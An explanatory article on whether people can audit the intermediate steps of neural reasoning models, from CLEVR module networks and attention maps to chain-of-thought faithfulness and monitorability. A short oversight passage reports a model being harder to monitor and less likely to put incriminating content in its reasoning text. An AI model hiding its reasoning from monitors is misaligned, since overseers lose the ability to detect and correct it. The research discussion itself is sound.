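# Whether people can follow and audit the intermediate steps of neural reasoning models

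## Neural networks that reason in steps

A multi-step reasoner is a neural network that reaches its answer through a sequence of intermediate results, at least some of which a person can inspect. Some networks that answer questions about pictures run a chain of small networks with names like "find" and "compare". At each step, others produce a map of the image regions they use. Language models write lines of reasoning before their final answer. In an ordinary neural network, the numbers computed between the input and the answer have no obvious interpretation.

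It is unclear how much a person can learn from the record of a network's steps, and whether that is enough to audit the network. People tend to read the record as they would a student's written working, as an account of how the answer came about and where it went wrong. But a reader may find every step clear and still be unable to predict whether the answer is right, and a wrong step may have had no effect on the answer.

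### A question about a gray block

In *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks*, Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2018) described a computer-drawn scene of cubes, spheres and cylinders, paired with the statement "There is a small gray block" and the question "are there any spheres to the left of it?" They split this problem into three sub-tasks: find the block, look for spheres to its left, and decide whether there are any. Hu and colleagues also remarked that authors often called such networks interpretable, but said they knew of no study that had checked this with people.

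The example comes from CLEVR, a collection of 100,000 scenes and about a million questions. Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016), in *CLEVR*, named it after Clever Hans, a horse in the 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people around it. Neural networks can also rely on cues. If the questions about a set of photographs mostly ask about the ground when snow covers it, a network can often answer "snow" correctly without looking at the photograph. Johnson and colleagues therefore built their scenes from three shapes, two sizes, two materials and eight colours, with three to ten objects per scene, and balanced the answers so that a network that reads only the question gets about one colour question in eight right.

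Each question also comes with a program, a short series of operations that computes the answer from the exact list of objects in the scene. For the question about the gray block, the program finds the small gray cube, selects the objects to its left, keeps the spheres and checks whether any remain. A researcher therefore knows the correct result of every operation, including the final answer. Johnson and colleagues meant CLEVR as a diagnostic and warned that high accuracy on it was not an end in itself, since a system hand-built for the CLEVR world might do well on it but fail on real pictures.

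### How different networks answer it

The neural module network is the oldest of the designs. In *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015) built a small set of modules, each a neural network meant to do one operation. They used a grammatical parse of the question to decide which modules to run and how to connect them, an arrangement called the layout. In the later version by Hu and colleagues, a learned controller replaces the parser. Three modules are enough to answer the question about the gray block. A find module produces an attention map, a grid of weights over the image, with high weights on the block. A transform module takes that map, along with the words "spheres" and "left", and produces a new map with high weights on any spheres to the left of the block. An answer module turns the last map into yes or no.

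A person can see the layout, the words that steer each module and the map that each module passes on, but not the arithmetic inside a module, so they can't tell why a map highlights the wrong object. A module's name may also not match what it does, because Andreas and colleagues trained all their modules together from pictures, questions and final answers, and relied on training to make each one specialise in the job its name describes. Their complete system also combined the modules' prediction with that of a separate network, which read the question but not the picture. This helps with a question like the colour of a bear, where brown is a sensible guess if the photograph is blurred, but a display of the modules doesn't show the separate network's contribution.

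Hudson and Manning (2018), in *Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning*, dropped named modules. Their network, MAC (for memory, attention and composition), repeats one general-purpose cell, twelve times in its standard form for CLEVR. At each repetition, the cell puts weights on the words of the question, uses the result to put weights on regions of the image, and updates a running memory with what it retrieves. For the question about the gray block, one would expect high weights on "small gray block" and on the block itself at an early step, and on "spheres" and "left" at a later one.

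Both sets of weights are visible at all twelve steps. But the steps have no names, and this question needs fewer than twelve, so a reader has to work out which ones mattered. The memory, a list of 512 numbers that carries results from one step to the next, is even harder to interpret. The network computes its answer from the final memory and the question. A viewer can see the weights concentrate on the block but can't tell what the memory then holds. MAC answered 98.9% of CLEVR questions correctly, while Hudson and Manning list human accuracy at 92.6%. The accuracy of such networks on CLEVR has not been in doubt since 2018, so the interesting question is what people can learn from them.

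A language model that accepts images answers the same question by writing out its reasoning, in text that many papers call a chain of thought. The text might read, "The small gray block is near the middle. To its left there is a large cylinder and, behind that, a cyan sphere. So the answer is yes." The model writes one word or part of a word at a time, computing each from the picture, the question and what it has written so far. Anyone can read the text without learning what a heat map is. But the text doesn't show the computation behind each word, including which part of the picture the model used to identify the cyan sphere, and it may omit some of the steps entirely.

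Visual programs combine the language model with the older idea of modules. *Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) presented VisProg, in which the language model GPT-3 writes a short program from an instruction and a few worked examples, without seeing the image. Each line calls one of twenty modules, including object detectors, image classifiers and arithmetic. The system combines the inputs and outputs of all the lines into what Gupta and Kembhavi call a visual rationale. *ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) had a language model write unrestricted Python code instead. Asked how many muffins each child in a photograph can have for it to be fair, the system wrote code that finds the muffins and the children, then divides the number of muffins by the number of children. The display shows eight muffins, two children and the answer, four.

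In the gray block example, such a program could fetch a box around the block and a box around each sphere, then compare their horizontal positions using arithmetic that anyone can check. Surís and colleagues say that this design "guarantees faithfulness by construction", where faithfulness is the degree to which the displayed steps match the computation that produced the answer. The claim is fair for the way the steps fit together, because the computer runs exactly the code displayed. It is less clear for the steps themselves, because the detector that returns the boxes is an ordinary neural network. The program does not show why the detector mistook a shiny cylinder for a sphere, or why the language model chose this program over another. The readable design was also not the most accurate. On GQA, a collection of compositional questions about photographs, ViperGPT answered 48.1% correctly,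 compared with 44.7% for a single end-to-end model that also had no training on GQA and 72.1% for the best network trained for the task.

### Attention as a weighted average

The maps in module networks and in MAC are both based on attention, which in its basic form is a weighted average. Suppose a network divides the picture into three regions, with a red sphere on the left, the gray block in the middle and bare floor on the right. The network describes each region with two numbers, one for how gray it is and one for how round.

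| Region | Grayness | Roundness | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left (red sphere) | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| Middle (gray block) | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.80 |
| Right (floor) | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.05 |

The network computes the weights from the question and earlier steps; here the block gets the most weight because it matches the words "small gray block". To get the average grayness, the network multiplies each region's grayness by its weight and adds the products: 0.015 + 0.72 + 0.015 = 0.75. The average roundness is 0.15. The next stage receives the pair (0.75, 0.15), which mostly describes the block, with a little of the sphere mixed in. The attention map is the column of weights, drawn over the picture as light and dark patches. MAC does the same with 196 regions and 512 numbers for each, and none of those numbers has a label like "grayness".

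The map shows how much each region contributed to the average, but not what it contributed or what later stages did with it. In MAC, the weights must add up to one even if no sphere stands to the left of the block, so the map may have a bright patch when the right answer is no. Counting is also harder, because two identical spheres with a weight of 0.5 each give the same average as one sphere with a weight of 1. Andreas and colleagues let the weights in their maps add up to any total, so one of their modules can check whether something is there, or count, using only a map. MAC has to use the contents of the average and its memory, which the viewer does not have, and it answers 99.5% of CLEVR's questions about existence correctly.

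### Records and later explanations

All the displays so far show something the network used to reach its answer. Another kind is calculated afterwards. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), a popular method of this kind, works on a wide range of existing image networks without redesigning or retraining them. The user picks an answer, such as "yes", and the method works backwards through the network to estimate how strongly each of its late image features raises that answer's score. It then adds the features together, weighted by these estimates, and keeps only the positive part. The result is a coarse heat map of the regions that supported "yes".

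Such a heat map can look exactly like an attention map, but the network would give the same answer if nobody had ever computed the heat map. Changing the weights in an attention map would produce a different average, and possibly a different answer. A record that the network uses is therefore at least a real part of the computation, though this does not settle whether it means what it appears to mean. Hu and colleagues also objected that a single heat map may leave out much of how a network solves a problem with several sub-tasks. For example, bright patches on the block and on a sphere do not show whether the network ever checked which was on the left.

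Reasoning text counts as a record because the model computes each word partly from the earlier ones. Users of commercial systems, however, often read something else. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for developers who use its Claude models, no setting returns the raw reasoning text. Developers can request a summary written by a different model, and the company's newest models return no reasoning by default. Such a summary is a later explanation, like the heat map, because Claude draws on the full text and never receives the summary. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, make a related distinction between the reasoning trace, which is the text a model produces before its answer, and the form in which a user sees it. Anyone who judges a model by its displayed reasoning is judging both the trace and its presentation.

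### Why people want the record

Developers want to follow a network's intermediate steps so that they can debug it. A wrong "no" to the question about the gray block could mean that the network missed the block, looked on the wrong side or failed to recognise a sphere, and each fault needs a different repair. Surís and colleagues complained that end-to-end models, which go from input to answer in one piece, offer "no way to audit the result of each step". Users usually cannot repair anything and have to decide whether to accept the answer. Selvaraju and colleagues thought that explanations would help people find failures while a system is weaker than they are, set the right level of trust once it is about as good, and learn from it when it is better, as in chess or Go.

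Researchers first had language models write out their steps because it improved the answers. Lim and colleagues, who classified 25 such methods, point out that the developers judged them mainly by accuracy. People now read the same text to decide whether an answer is correct.

Oversight is the newest use of reasoning text, and the first reader is usually another program. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes monitoring all of the model's activity inside the company, including its reasoning text, for signs of misbehaviour. It also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor and less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning text. An incomplete record matters more for oversight than for debugging, because the missing part may be exactly what the monitor is meant to catch.

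### Longer records

In late 2026 the leading systems are language models, and their records are far longer than three modules or twelve cells. The best measurements come from small open models, because researchers can collect their full text. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) collected 6,000 reasoning texts that Qwen3-8B, an open model from China, wrote on 60 problems from a mathematics competition for American school students. Counting each non-empty line as a step, they found a median of 330 steps on the 2024 problems and 405 on the 2025 problems. The texts averaged about 9,000 words, and in more than 90% of them the model went back at least once to reconsider something it had written.

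Even the number of steps depends on the unit used to count them. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) counted by sentence and found that another open model's answers to ten hard mathematics problems averaged 144 sentences. A model computes each word from all the words before it, which makes the process hard to divide. They chose sentences because a sentence is more coherent than a single word and less likely than a paragraph to combine several steps. In a module network, by contrast, the designers decide in advance what counts as a step.

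Module networks are still the cleanest test case, even though language models overtook them in general use years ago, because they have only a few named steps. On the CLEVR image dataset, a researcher can also compare the output of each step with the correct one. If people cannot follow three named steps about a scene whose contents are fully known, there is less reason to expect them to audit four hundred lines of a language model's algebra. However, sentences may be easier to judge than highlighted regions of an image.

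## What it means to understand a model's steps

Researchers have called a model "interpretable" because people found it easy to read, because people could predict its answers, or because its explanations were true. A model can have one of these properties without the others. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers often claimed interpretability without defining it, and asked that every claim include a specific definition and evidence that the model meets it.

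### Following the steps

Lipton's strictest definition is simulatability, which means that a person can take the input and the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. No network that answers questions about photographs comes close to meeting this standard. Size can matter more than the type of model, since a long enough list of plain rules is harder to work through than a small neural network. Lipton also described a weaker property, decomposability, which requires an intuitive explanation for each input, parameter and calculation. A module network is decomposable down to the level of its modules if their names are accurate. But simple parts can also mislead. In a model that estimates flu risk by adding up weighted factors, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes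 old age.

Most work on reasoning text uses a looser notion, legibility, which is how easily a reader can follow the displayed steps, whether or not those steps reflect the model's computation. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) score legibility from 0, for gibberish or a language other than the user's, to 4, for text that is easy to follow throughout. Confused or mistaken reasoning can still score 4. They had a language model grade the reasoning of five models on hard problems that the models had solved, and the average scores ranged from 97% to 99.9% of the maximum.

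In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested whether a reader can use a reasoning text by giving a weaker model the opening part and checking whether it could finish the problem. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was the most accurate of the twelve models tested but ranked eleventh on this measure, even though it scored 99.7% on Emmons and colleagues' scale. The two studies used partly different problems, so their results are only roughly comparable. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that concise reasoning gives a weaker reader less help. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish evidence of legibility but define it differently, which makes their results hard to compare.

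Subjective understanding is a person's own rating of how clear the model's steps are. Hu and colleagues measured it by showing people the maps, the highlighted words and the final answer, and asking whether the model's reasoning was clear, mostly clear, somewhat unclear or unclear. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) calls this kind of test human-grounded, because people do a simplified task. In an application-grounded test, people do the real task, as when doctors use a system's explanations to make diagnoses. A functionally grounded test involves no people and relies on a proxy, such as the number of factors a model uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim advised researchers to match their claims to their tests, so a clarity rating supports only a claim about clarity.

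### Predicting the answer

Forward prediction is a person's ability to predict a model's answer, or whether it will be right, from the displayed steps without seeing the answer. Hu and colleagues hid the answer and used equal numbers of right and wrong ones, so that guessing would score 50%. In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) separated failure prediction, in which people say whether the model will answer correctly, from the harder task of knowledge prediction, in which they pick its exact answer. Always guessing "correct" would have scored 58% on their failure prediction task, and always choosing the model's most common answer to each question would have scored 31% on knowledge prediction.

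People can also beat these baselines without understanding any steps. The network in that study usually answered "no" to "Is it raining?", whatever the picture showed, and anyone who noticed this pattern could predict the answer. A fair measurement therefore compares people who see the steps with people who see only the picture and the question.

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a more demanding test, counterfactual simulation, in which a person sees the input, the explanation and the answer, and has to say what change would produce a different answer. If the model's answer is that a sphere is to the left of the gray block, the person might propose moving the sphere to the right. The researcher can then make the change and run the model again.

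### Faithful and plausible explanations

Faithfulness is how well the displayed steps match the model's computation, and plausibility is how convincing people find them. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that researchers often confuse the two. It also argues that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because they would already have to know how the model worked, and then they would not need the explanation. Readers' ratings therefore measure plausibility. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out that an explanation can be plausible even if it is unfaithful and the answer is wrong.

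An explanation can also help users make better decisions without being faithful to how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights words in a text as its explanation. It highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, so they would do better with the explanations than without them, even though the highlighting would not show which words the model had used.

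Researchers usually measure faithfulness by changing something and running the model again. If an explanation is faithful, erasing the words it marks as important should change the answer, and keeping only those words should leave it the same. With reasoning text, researchers can delete or alter a step. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) instead tests whether a predictor that sees the model's reasoning and answer for one question can predict its answer to a slightly altered one. A cue like the highlighted commas would be less useful in this test, because knowing that an answer is wrong does not show how the model will answer a different question. All of these tests are indirect, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that they rest on different assumptions and can lead to different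 conclusions.

Module networks allow a more direct check, because each module has a stated job. Module-wise faithfulness is the degree to which each module's output matches that job. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, measured it by having annotators draw boxes around the objects each module should return, then comparing these with the boxes to which the module gave a probability above one half. Precision is the share of the module's boxes that are right, and recall is the share of the annotators' boxes that the module found. If a picture contains two dogs and the find module returns only one, precision is 1 and recall is 0.5. F1, the usual combined score, is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5), or about 0.67.

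Jacovi and Goldberg objected to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation that is simpler than the model must leave something out, so the two will always differ on some input. They proposed asking how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or group of similar inputs, and whether that is enough for the purpose. Later work has moved in this direction. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of reasoning models, reviews such research and says that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning.

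### Finding the fault and trusting the answer

Error localisation means finding the first step at which the reasoning went wrong. To measure it, a researcher takes wrong answers whose first faulty step is already known and counts how often people find that step. A random guess is right one time in three when there are three steps, and one time in 400 when there are 400. *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms* (2024) presents error localisation as a straightforward benefit of explanations, saying that if the answer is wrong, "we can narrow down the failed step". Subramanian and colleagues were more cautious, because modules can do parts of each other's tasks, which makes it hard to tell which one caused the error. A developer who wants to repair the model also needs to know whether correcting the step would correct the answer.

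Calibrated trust is confidence that rises and falls with the actual chance that the answer is right. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) credits the idea to Lee and See, who described two errors, relying too much on an untrustworthy system and relying too little on a trustworthy one. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) includes a measure that is positive when trust is too high, negative when it is too low and zero when it is right.

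For an audit, researchers need to compare a reader's confidence in a model's right answers with their confidence in its wrong ones, as well as comparing average confidence with accuracy. Suppose a model gets eight answers out of ten right, and a reader is 80% confident in each of them. The reader's average confidence matches the model's accuracy exactly, but the reader can't tell which two answers are wrong.

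A user can also trust a reliable model for reasons unrelated to its reliability. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) calls trust warranted only if the model's trustworthiness causes it. Warranted trust can come from the model's reasoning or its observed behaviour, so a user who has watched a model pass many relevant tests may have good grounds for trusting it without reading any of its steps.

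### Two kinds of audit

A person can audit a model's steps for soundness or for process. A soundness audit checks whether the written steps are a good argument for the answer, while a process audit checks whether the model used those steps to compute it. Suppose a language model has seen a competition problem in training, recalls that the answer is 204, and then writes out a valid proof. The proof passes a soundness audit, so a reader who checks it can be sure that the answer is 204. It fails a process audit because the model did not use it to produce the answer. If someone changed a number in the problem, the model might still answer 204.

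A soundness audit requires knowledge of the subject but not of the model. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that reported a security hole in C code. According to the model, hidden null characters, which mark the end of a string in C, would make the program reserve too little memory for two copies of the string. This is wrong because the function that measures the string and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character. A C programmer can see the mistake without knowing how the model works. A panel of three language models had the reference answer but still approved the analysis.

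Philosophers similarly distinguish between having good reasons for a belief and holding the belief for those reasons. *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes basing as the relation between a belief and a reason for which someone holds it. Most accounts require basing for a justified belief, although Silva disputes this in *Does Doxastic Justification Have a Basing Requirement?*. Someone who needs only the answer to one mathematics problem doesn't need the model to have based its answer on the proof it gives, because they can check the proof. A developer who wants to know how the model will handle the next problem has more reason to care about basing.

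Checking whether a model's argument is sound is also less useful when good arguments exist on both sides. Lipton pointed out that people have explained admissions decisions by citing virtues like "leadership", and that these explanations often hid racial or gender discrimination. A model that ranks job applicants could likewise write a reasonable case for a candidate it had already favoured for a bad reason, and checking that case would not expose the bad reason.

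Oversight researchers often aim for monitorability, which is narrower than a full process audit. A behaviour such as cheating is monitorable if a given monitor, human or machine, can detect it from the record more accurately than a simple baseline. Li and colleagues argue that evidence of faithfulness does not establish monitorability, or vice versa. If the subject is too difficult for a monitor, it may miss misconduct that is plainly described in a faithful text. A monitor may also catch misconduct from a clue in an unfaithful text.

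### Hard cases

Lipton described a system in which one model learned to play a game and another learned to describe its strategies by imitating explanations from human players. Readers might find the second model's log perfectly clear, and might even predict the next move from it if the first model often plays as a person would. But deleting the log would not change any moves, so it fails a process audit however well it does on the other tests.

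A record of a model's reasoning can be faithful even if nobody can read it. MAC's memory is an example, because the network uses it at every step but a viewer cannot interpret it. Emmons and colleagues score legibility separately from coverage, which is the extent to which a text contains the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. A text in an invented language can score 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage if an expert who decoded it would find every step there. An ordinary reader cannot use such a record, but it has better prospects than the clear log, because translation could make the record readable but could not make the log part of the computation.

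A model can reach a right answer through a wrong step. Subramanian and colleagues show a network judging the statement "All the dogs are black" for a picture of two dogs, one of which is not black. The network correctly answered "false", although its find module had missed one of the dogs. If a network often recovers from such mistakes, readers who lose confidence every time they see one will trust it too little. They need to know how often a faulty step leads to a wrong answer, which they can't learn from a single record of its steps.

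Two steps in a model's reasoning can be redundant. For example, the text about the gray block might mention a cyan sphere to its left and then a red one, either of which is enough for the answer "yes". A researcher could edit the text and measure the probability that the model answers "yes".

| Steps left in the text | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| Both spheres | 0.97 |
| Cyan sphere only | 0.95 |
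| Red sphere only | 0.95 |
| Neither | 0.10 |

Deleting either step alone lowers the probability by only 0.02, so a researcher who deletes one step at a time would conclude that neither matters. Deleting both lowers it by 0.87. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, compares this to two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would have broken even if one of them had not thrown, but it would be odd to say that neither rock broke it. Mueller recommends testing combinations of causes, and adding causes as well as removing them. In the present example, adding one sphere to a text that mentions neither raises the probability by 0.85. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since a text of 400 steps contains 79,800 pairs.

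Sometimes a backup cause acts only when the main cause is missing. Mueller cites studies that found such backups among the internal parts of language models, but notes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous redundancy, in which both causes act at once, in large models. Redundancy does not complicate a soundness audit, because the argument holds as long as one of the two redundant steps is correct.

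### The argument for auditing

Doshi-Velez and Kim described the popular idea that if a system can explain its reasoning, people can check whether that reasoning is sound. For a system that displays its steps, the full argument requires five premises.

1. The displayed steps help produce the answer.
2. Each step does what its label or wording says.
3. The reader's account of how the steps connect matches the model's use of them.
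4. The reader can tell a faulty step from a sound one in the time available.
5. The reader's confidence follows those checks.

If all five premises are true, a person who reads the steps can audit the model. In a soundness audit, the reader checks each step directly as a claim about the picture or the problem. This needs only premises 4 and 5, as long as the displayed argument is complete and ends in the model's answer. A process audit also needs premises 1 to 3, because without them the reader may be checking something other than the model's computation.

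The main objection to premise 1 is that a model may reach its answer some other way and produce the steps alongside it. The risk is greater with easy questions, which a language model may be able to answer without writing anything out. Emmons and colleagues therefore tested legibility and coverage only on problems they considered hard enough to require written reasoning. Experiments that cut or alter the steps can test the premise, though redundancy limits what they can show.

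It is doubtful that each module does only what its name says, because training usually rewards the final answer alone. If a "find" module also does some of the filtering and the answers are equally good, nothing in training corrects it. Similarly, a model may write "let me check this" without checking anything. Researchers can compare module outputs with the correct ones, as Subramanian and colleagues did, but most sentences in a reasoning text have no known correct version to compare them with.

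The difficulty with premise 3 is that even accurate steps may not fit together as readers suppose. Readers tend to assume that if one step led to another, and that one led to the answer, the answer depended on both. In Mueller's counterexample, a hiker sees a boulder rolling towards them, ducks, and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking saved the hiker, but the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, a mistake that a model later corrects in its reasoning text causes the correction, but the answer would have been the same without the mistake. Layouts can also mislead readers. Hu and colleagues suspected that a network trained to imitate expert-designed layouts might display an intuitive layout but solve the problem differently.

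The obstacles to premise 4 are that readers may lack time or expertise. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi counted a median of 405 steps in one model's answers to competition problems, which would take more than an hour to read at ten seconds per step. Doshi-Velez and Kim noted that a scientist may have hours to study an explanation, while a decision at a patient's bedside has to be quick. The reader also needs to know the subject well enough to recognise a mistake. Even with ample time and access to the reference answers, Li and colleagues' panels of language models labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect security analyses as incorrect. The premise is supported by the fact that checking is often much easier than solving. A person who could not have found a proof may still be able to verify each line, but this helps less when the steps are judgements about evidence or risk.

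Premise 5 fails if confidence comes from the appearance of the steps rather than from checking them. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. They thought a plausible but unfaithful explanation might be the worst possible case there. Summaries add to the risk because, as Li and colleagues warn, they can remove the hesitations and corrections that would have made a reader less sure. People also have less reason to check the steps of an accurate model. A user who knows a model is right 98% of the time may sensibly skip the steps, and will then be just as confident in the 2% of answers that are wrong.

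## How attention maps and module outputs are computed

For each step, the Stack Neural Module Network (Stack-NMN), which Hu and colleagues built in 2018, displays the name of a module, the question words with the highest weights, and the module's output, which is usually a map. All three come from the network's actual calculation, but the display omits several other parts of that calculation.

### The controller and modules of Stack-NMN

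The controller, the small neural network that steers the modules, turns each word into a list of numbers hₛ, which also reflects the surrounding words, and turns the whole question into a list q. At each step it combines q with its own instruction from the previous step to produce a new list, u. It then computes two sets of weights from u:

- Module weights: softmax(MLP(u)), where MLP is a small network that gives each module a score.
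- Word weights: softmax(W(u ⊙ hₛ)), which has one score for each word.

W is a set of numbers learned in training, and ⊙ means multiplying two lists number by number. Softmax turns scores into positive weights that add up to one by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If two modules have scores of 4 and 0, their weights are 54.6/55.6 = 0.98 and 1/55.6 = 0.02. The controller then uses the word weights to average the word lists. Hu and colleagues call this average the textual parameter, c, and every module receives it as its instruction for that step. The same Find module can therefore look for gray blocks at one step and red spheres at another.

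Stack-NMN has nine modules. The table gives the formulas for the six most important. In these formulas, x is the list of image features in each region, a is an incoming attention map, and Σ is a sum over all regions. A convolution (conv) is a learned calculation that the module repeats across the image. Each W is a different set of learned numbers.

| Module | Takes | Computes |
|---|---|---|
| Find | no map | map = conv₂(conv₁(x) ⊙ Wc) |
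| Transform | one map | map = conv₂(conv₁(x) ⊙ W₁Σ(a ⊙ x) ⊙ W₂c) |
| And | two maps | map = min(a₁, a₂) |
| Filter | one map | map = And(a, Find()) |
| Answer | one map | scores = W₁ᵀ(W₂Σ(a ⊙ x) ⊙ W₃c) |
| Compare | two maps | scores = W₁ᵀ(W₂Σ(a₁ ⊙ x) ⊙ W₃Σ(a₂ ⊙ x) ⊙ W₄c) |

The Find module scores each region by how well its features match the textual parameter. The Transform module first sums the features under the incoming map into a rough description of the block, then scores every region using that description and the textual parameter. The And module takes the smaller of two values in each region, so its map is bright only where both incoming maps are bright. The Answer module sums the features under a map into one list and converts that list into a score for each possible answer. The Compare module does the same with two maps.

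Only one of these formulas, And's, guarantees that the module does what its name describes. Nothing in Transform's formula refers to direction, for example, so the module has to learn from training what to do with the word "left". Some names are also vague. Hu and colleagues merged previously separate modules for counting, checking existence and describing into one Answer module, so a viewer has to work out from the highlighted words which of these it is doing.

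Modules exchange maps through a stack, in which the last map added is the first one removed. Find adds a map, Transform removes one and adds another, and Compare removes two. The network can therefore keep a map of the block while it computes a map of the sphere, and then compare them. Hu and colleagues chose a stack over a memory that modules could change freely because they wanted modules to work like functions in a computer program, which exchange only inputs and results.

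At every step, the network runs all nine modules on the current stack rather than choosing one, then averages the nine resulting stacks using the module weights. Training makes many small adjustments, each based on how a tiny change in one number would affect the answer. Averaging ensures that every tiny change has some effect, whereas if the network picked a single module, a tiny change in the controller would usually leave the choice, and so the answer, exactly the same. Hu and colleagues' earlier network, N2NMN, did pick single modules, so they had to train it by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error.

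### The gray block in numbers

The following numbers are invented. The question and the three-region picture are the same as before. The (grayness, roundness) values are (0.1, 1.0) for the red sphere on the left, (0.9, 0.0) for the gray block and (0.3, 0.0) for the floor.

At step 1, the controller puts most of its word weight on "gray" and "block". Suppose, for simplicity, that it puts all of its module weight on Find and that the textual parameter multiplies grayness by 1.0 and roundness by −0.1. The sphere then scores 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.0, the block scores 0.9 and the floor, which is slightly gray, scores 0.3.

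At step 2, the highest word weights are on "spheres" and "left", and the module weights are 0.98 for Transform and 0.02 for Filter. Transform returns the map (0.8, 0.1, 0.0). Filter searches the already bright regions for spheres, finds none, and returns (0, 0, 0). The weighted average is 0.98 times Transform's map, or about (0.78, 0.10, 0.00).

At step 3, Answer multiplies the features by the weights in this map and adds them up. The total roundness is 0.78 × 1.0 = 0.78, and the total grayness is 0.78 × 0.1 + 0.10 × 0.9, or about 0.17. Answer converts these totals into scores of, say, 2.1 for "yes" and −0.4 for "no".

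| Step | Module displayed | Words displayed | Output displayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find | gray, block | 0.00, 0.90, 0.30 |
| 2 | Transform | spheres, left | 0.78, 0.10, 0.00 |
| 3 | Answer | any, spheres | yes |

If the weights at step 2 had been 0.60 for Transform and 0.40 for Filter, the sphere's value in the averaged map would have been only 0.48. The display would still have shown Transform, because it includes only the module with the highest weight.

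### What the display leaves out

In practice, one module usually has almost all the weight. Hu and colleagues measured the entropy of the module weights, which is zero when one module has all the weight and rises as the weight spreads out. The average was 0.082 for a network trained without the correct layouts, which they equate to more than 98% of the weight on one module. With the correct layouts, it was 0.000075, or more than 99.99% on one module. But a low average doesn't rule out exceptions. A network that put all its weight on one module at nine steps out of ten, and split it evenly between two modules at the tenth, would have an average entropy close to 0.082.

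Hu and colleagues also tested the trained network using only the highest-weighted module at each step, so that it ran exactly the displayed layout. Accuracy on CLEVR fell from 96.5% to 94.8% for the network trained with correct layouts. Without correct layouts, it fell to 90.0%, compared with 93.0% for the network trained only to answer questions and 93.9% for a version that had also learned to locate described objects. They concluded that Stack-NMN works much like earlier networks that run one module at a time. This seems right for most questions, but a loss of three points means that at least 3% of answers depended on modules missing from the display. These may include the cases an auditor most needs to understand.

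The 1.7-point drop for the network trained with layouts is surprising, given how little weight its other modules had. It may have happened because the modules' scores have no upper limit, so a module with a tiny weight can still make a difference if its output is large.

The answer may also depend on information that doesn't pass through the attention maps. In Hu and colleagues' paper, the final answer is a weighted sum of the scores from Answer and Compare over all the steps. *Structure Learning for Neural Module Networks* (Pahuja, Fu and colleagues, 2019) describes a different final stage for the same network. In that version, the answer modules produce a list of "memory features" at each step and pass it to the answer modules at the next step. A classifier then computes the answer from the last list and from q, the encoding of the whole question. If that description is correct, the question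 has a direct route to the answer that none of the displayed steps show, much like the separate question-only network that Andreas and colleagues used in 2015.

### Training with correct layouts

With layout supervision, researchers train a network on the correct answer to each question and the correct sequence of modules, called the "expert layout". On CLEVR, they can derive this layout from the program that comes with every question. Stack-NMN's training penalises module weights that differ from the expert layout. The supervision covers only which module runs, not what it outputs, so a network can learn to select Find at the right step without Find returning the right objects.

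Earlier module networks depended heavily on these layouts. According to Hu and colleagues, N2NMN answered 83.7% of CLEVR questions correctly with layout supervision and 69.0% without it. A 2017 module network by Justin Johnson and colleagues reached 96.9% with supervision and did not learn the task without it. Stack-NMN lost only 3.5 points without supervision, though not in every training run. In the notes published with their code, Hu and colleagues warn that training without layouts sometimes gets stuck at a poor solution. They trained the network four times and kept the version that did best on validation data.

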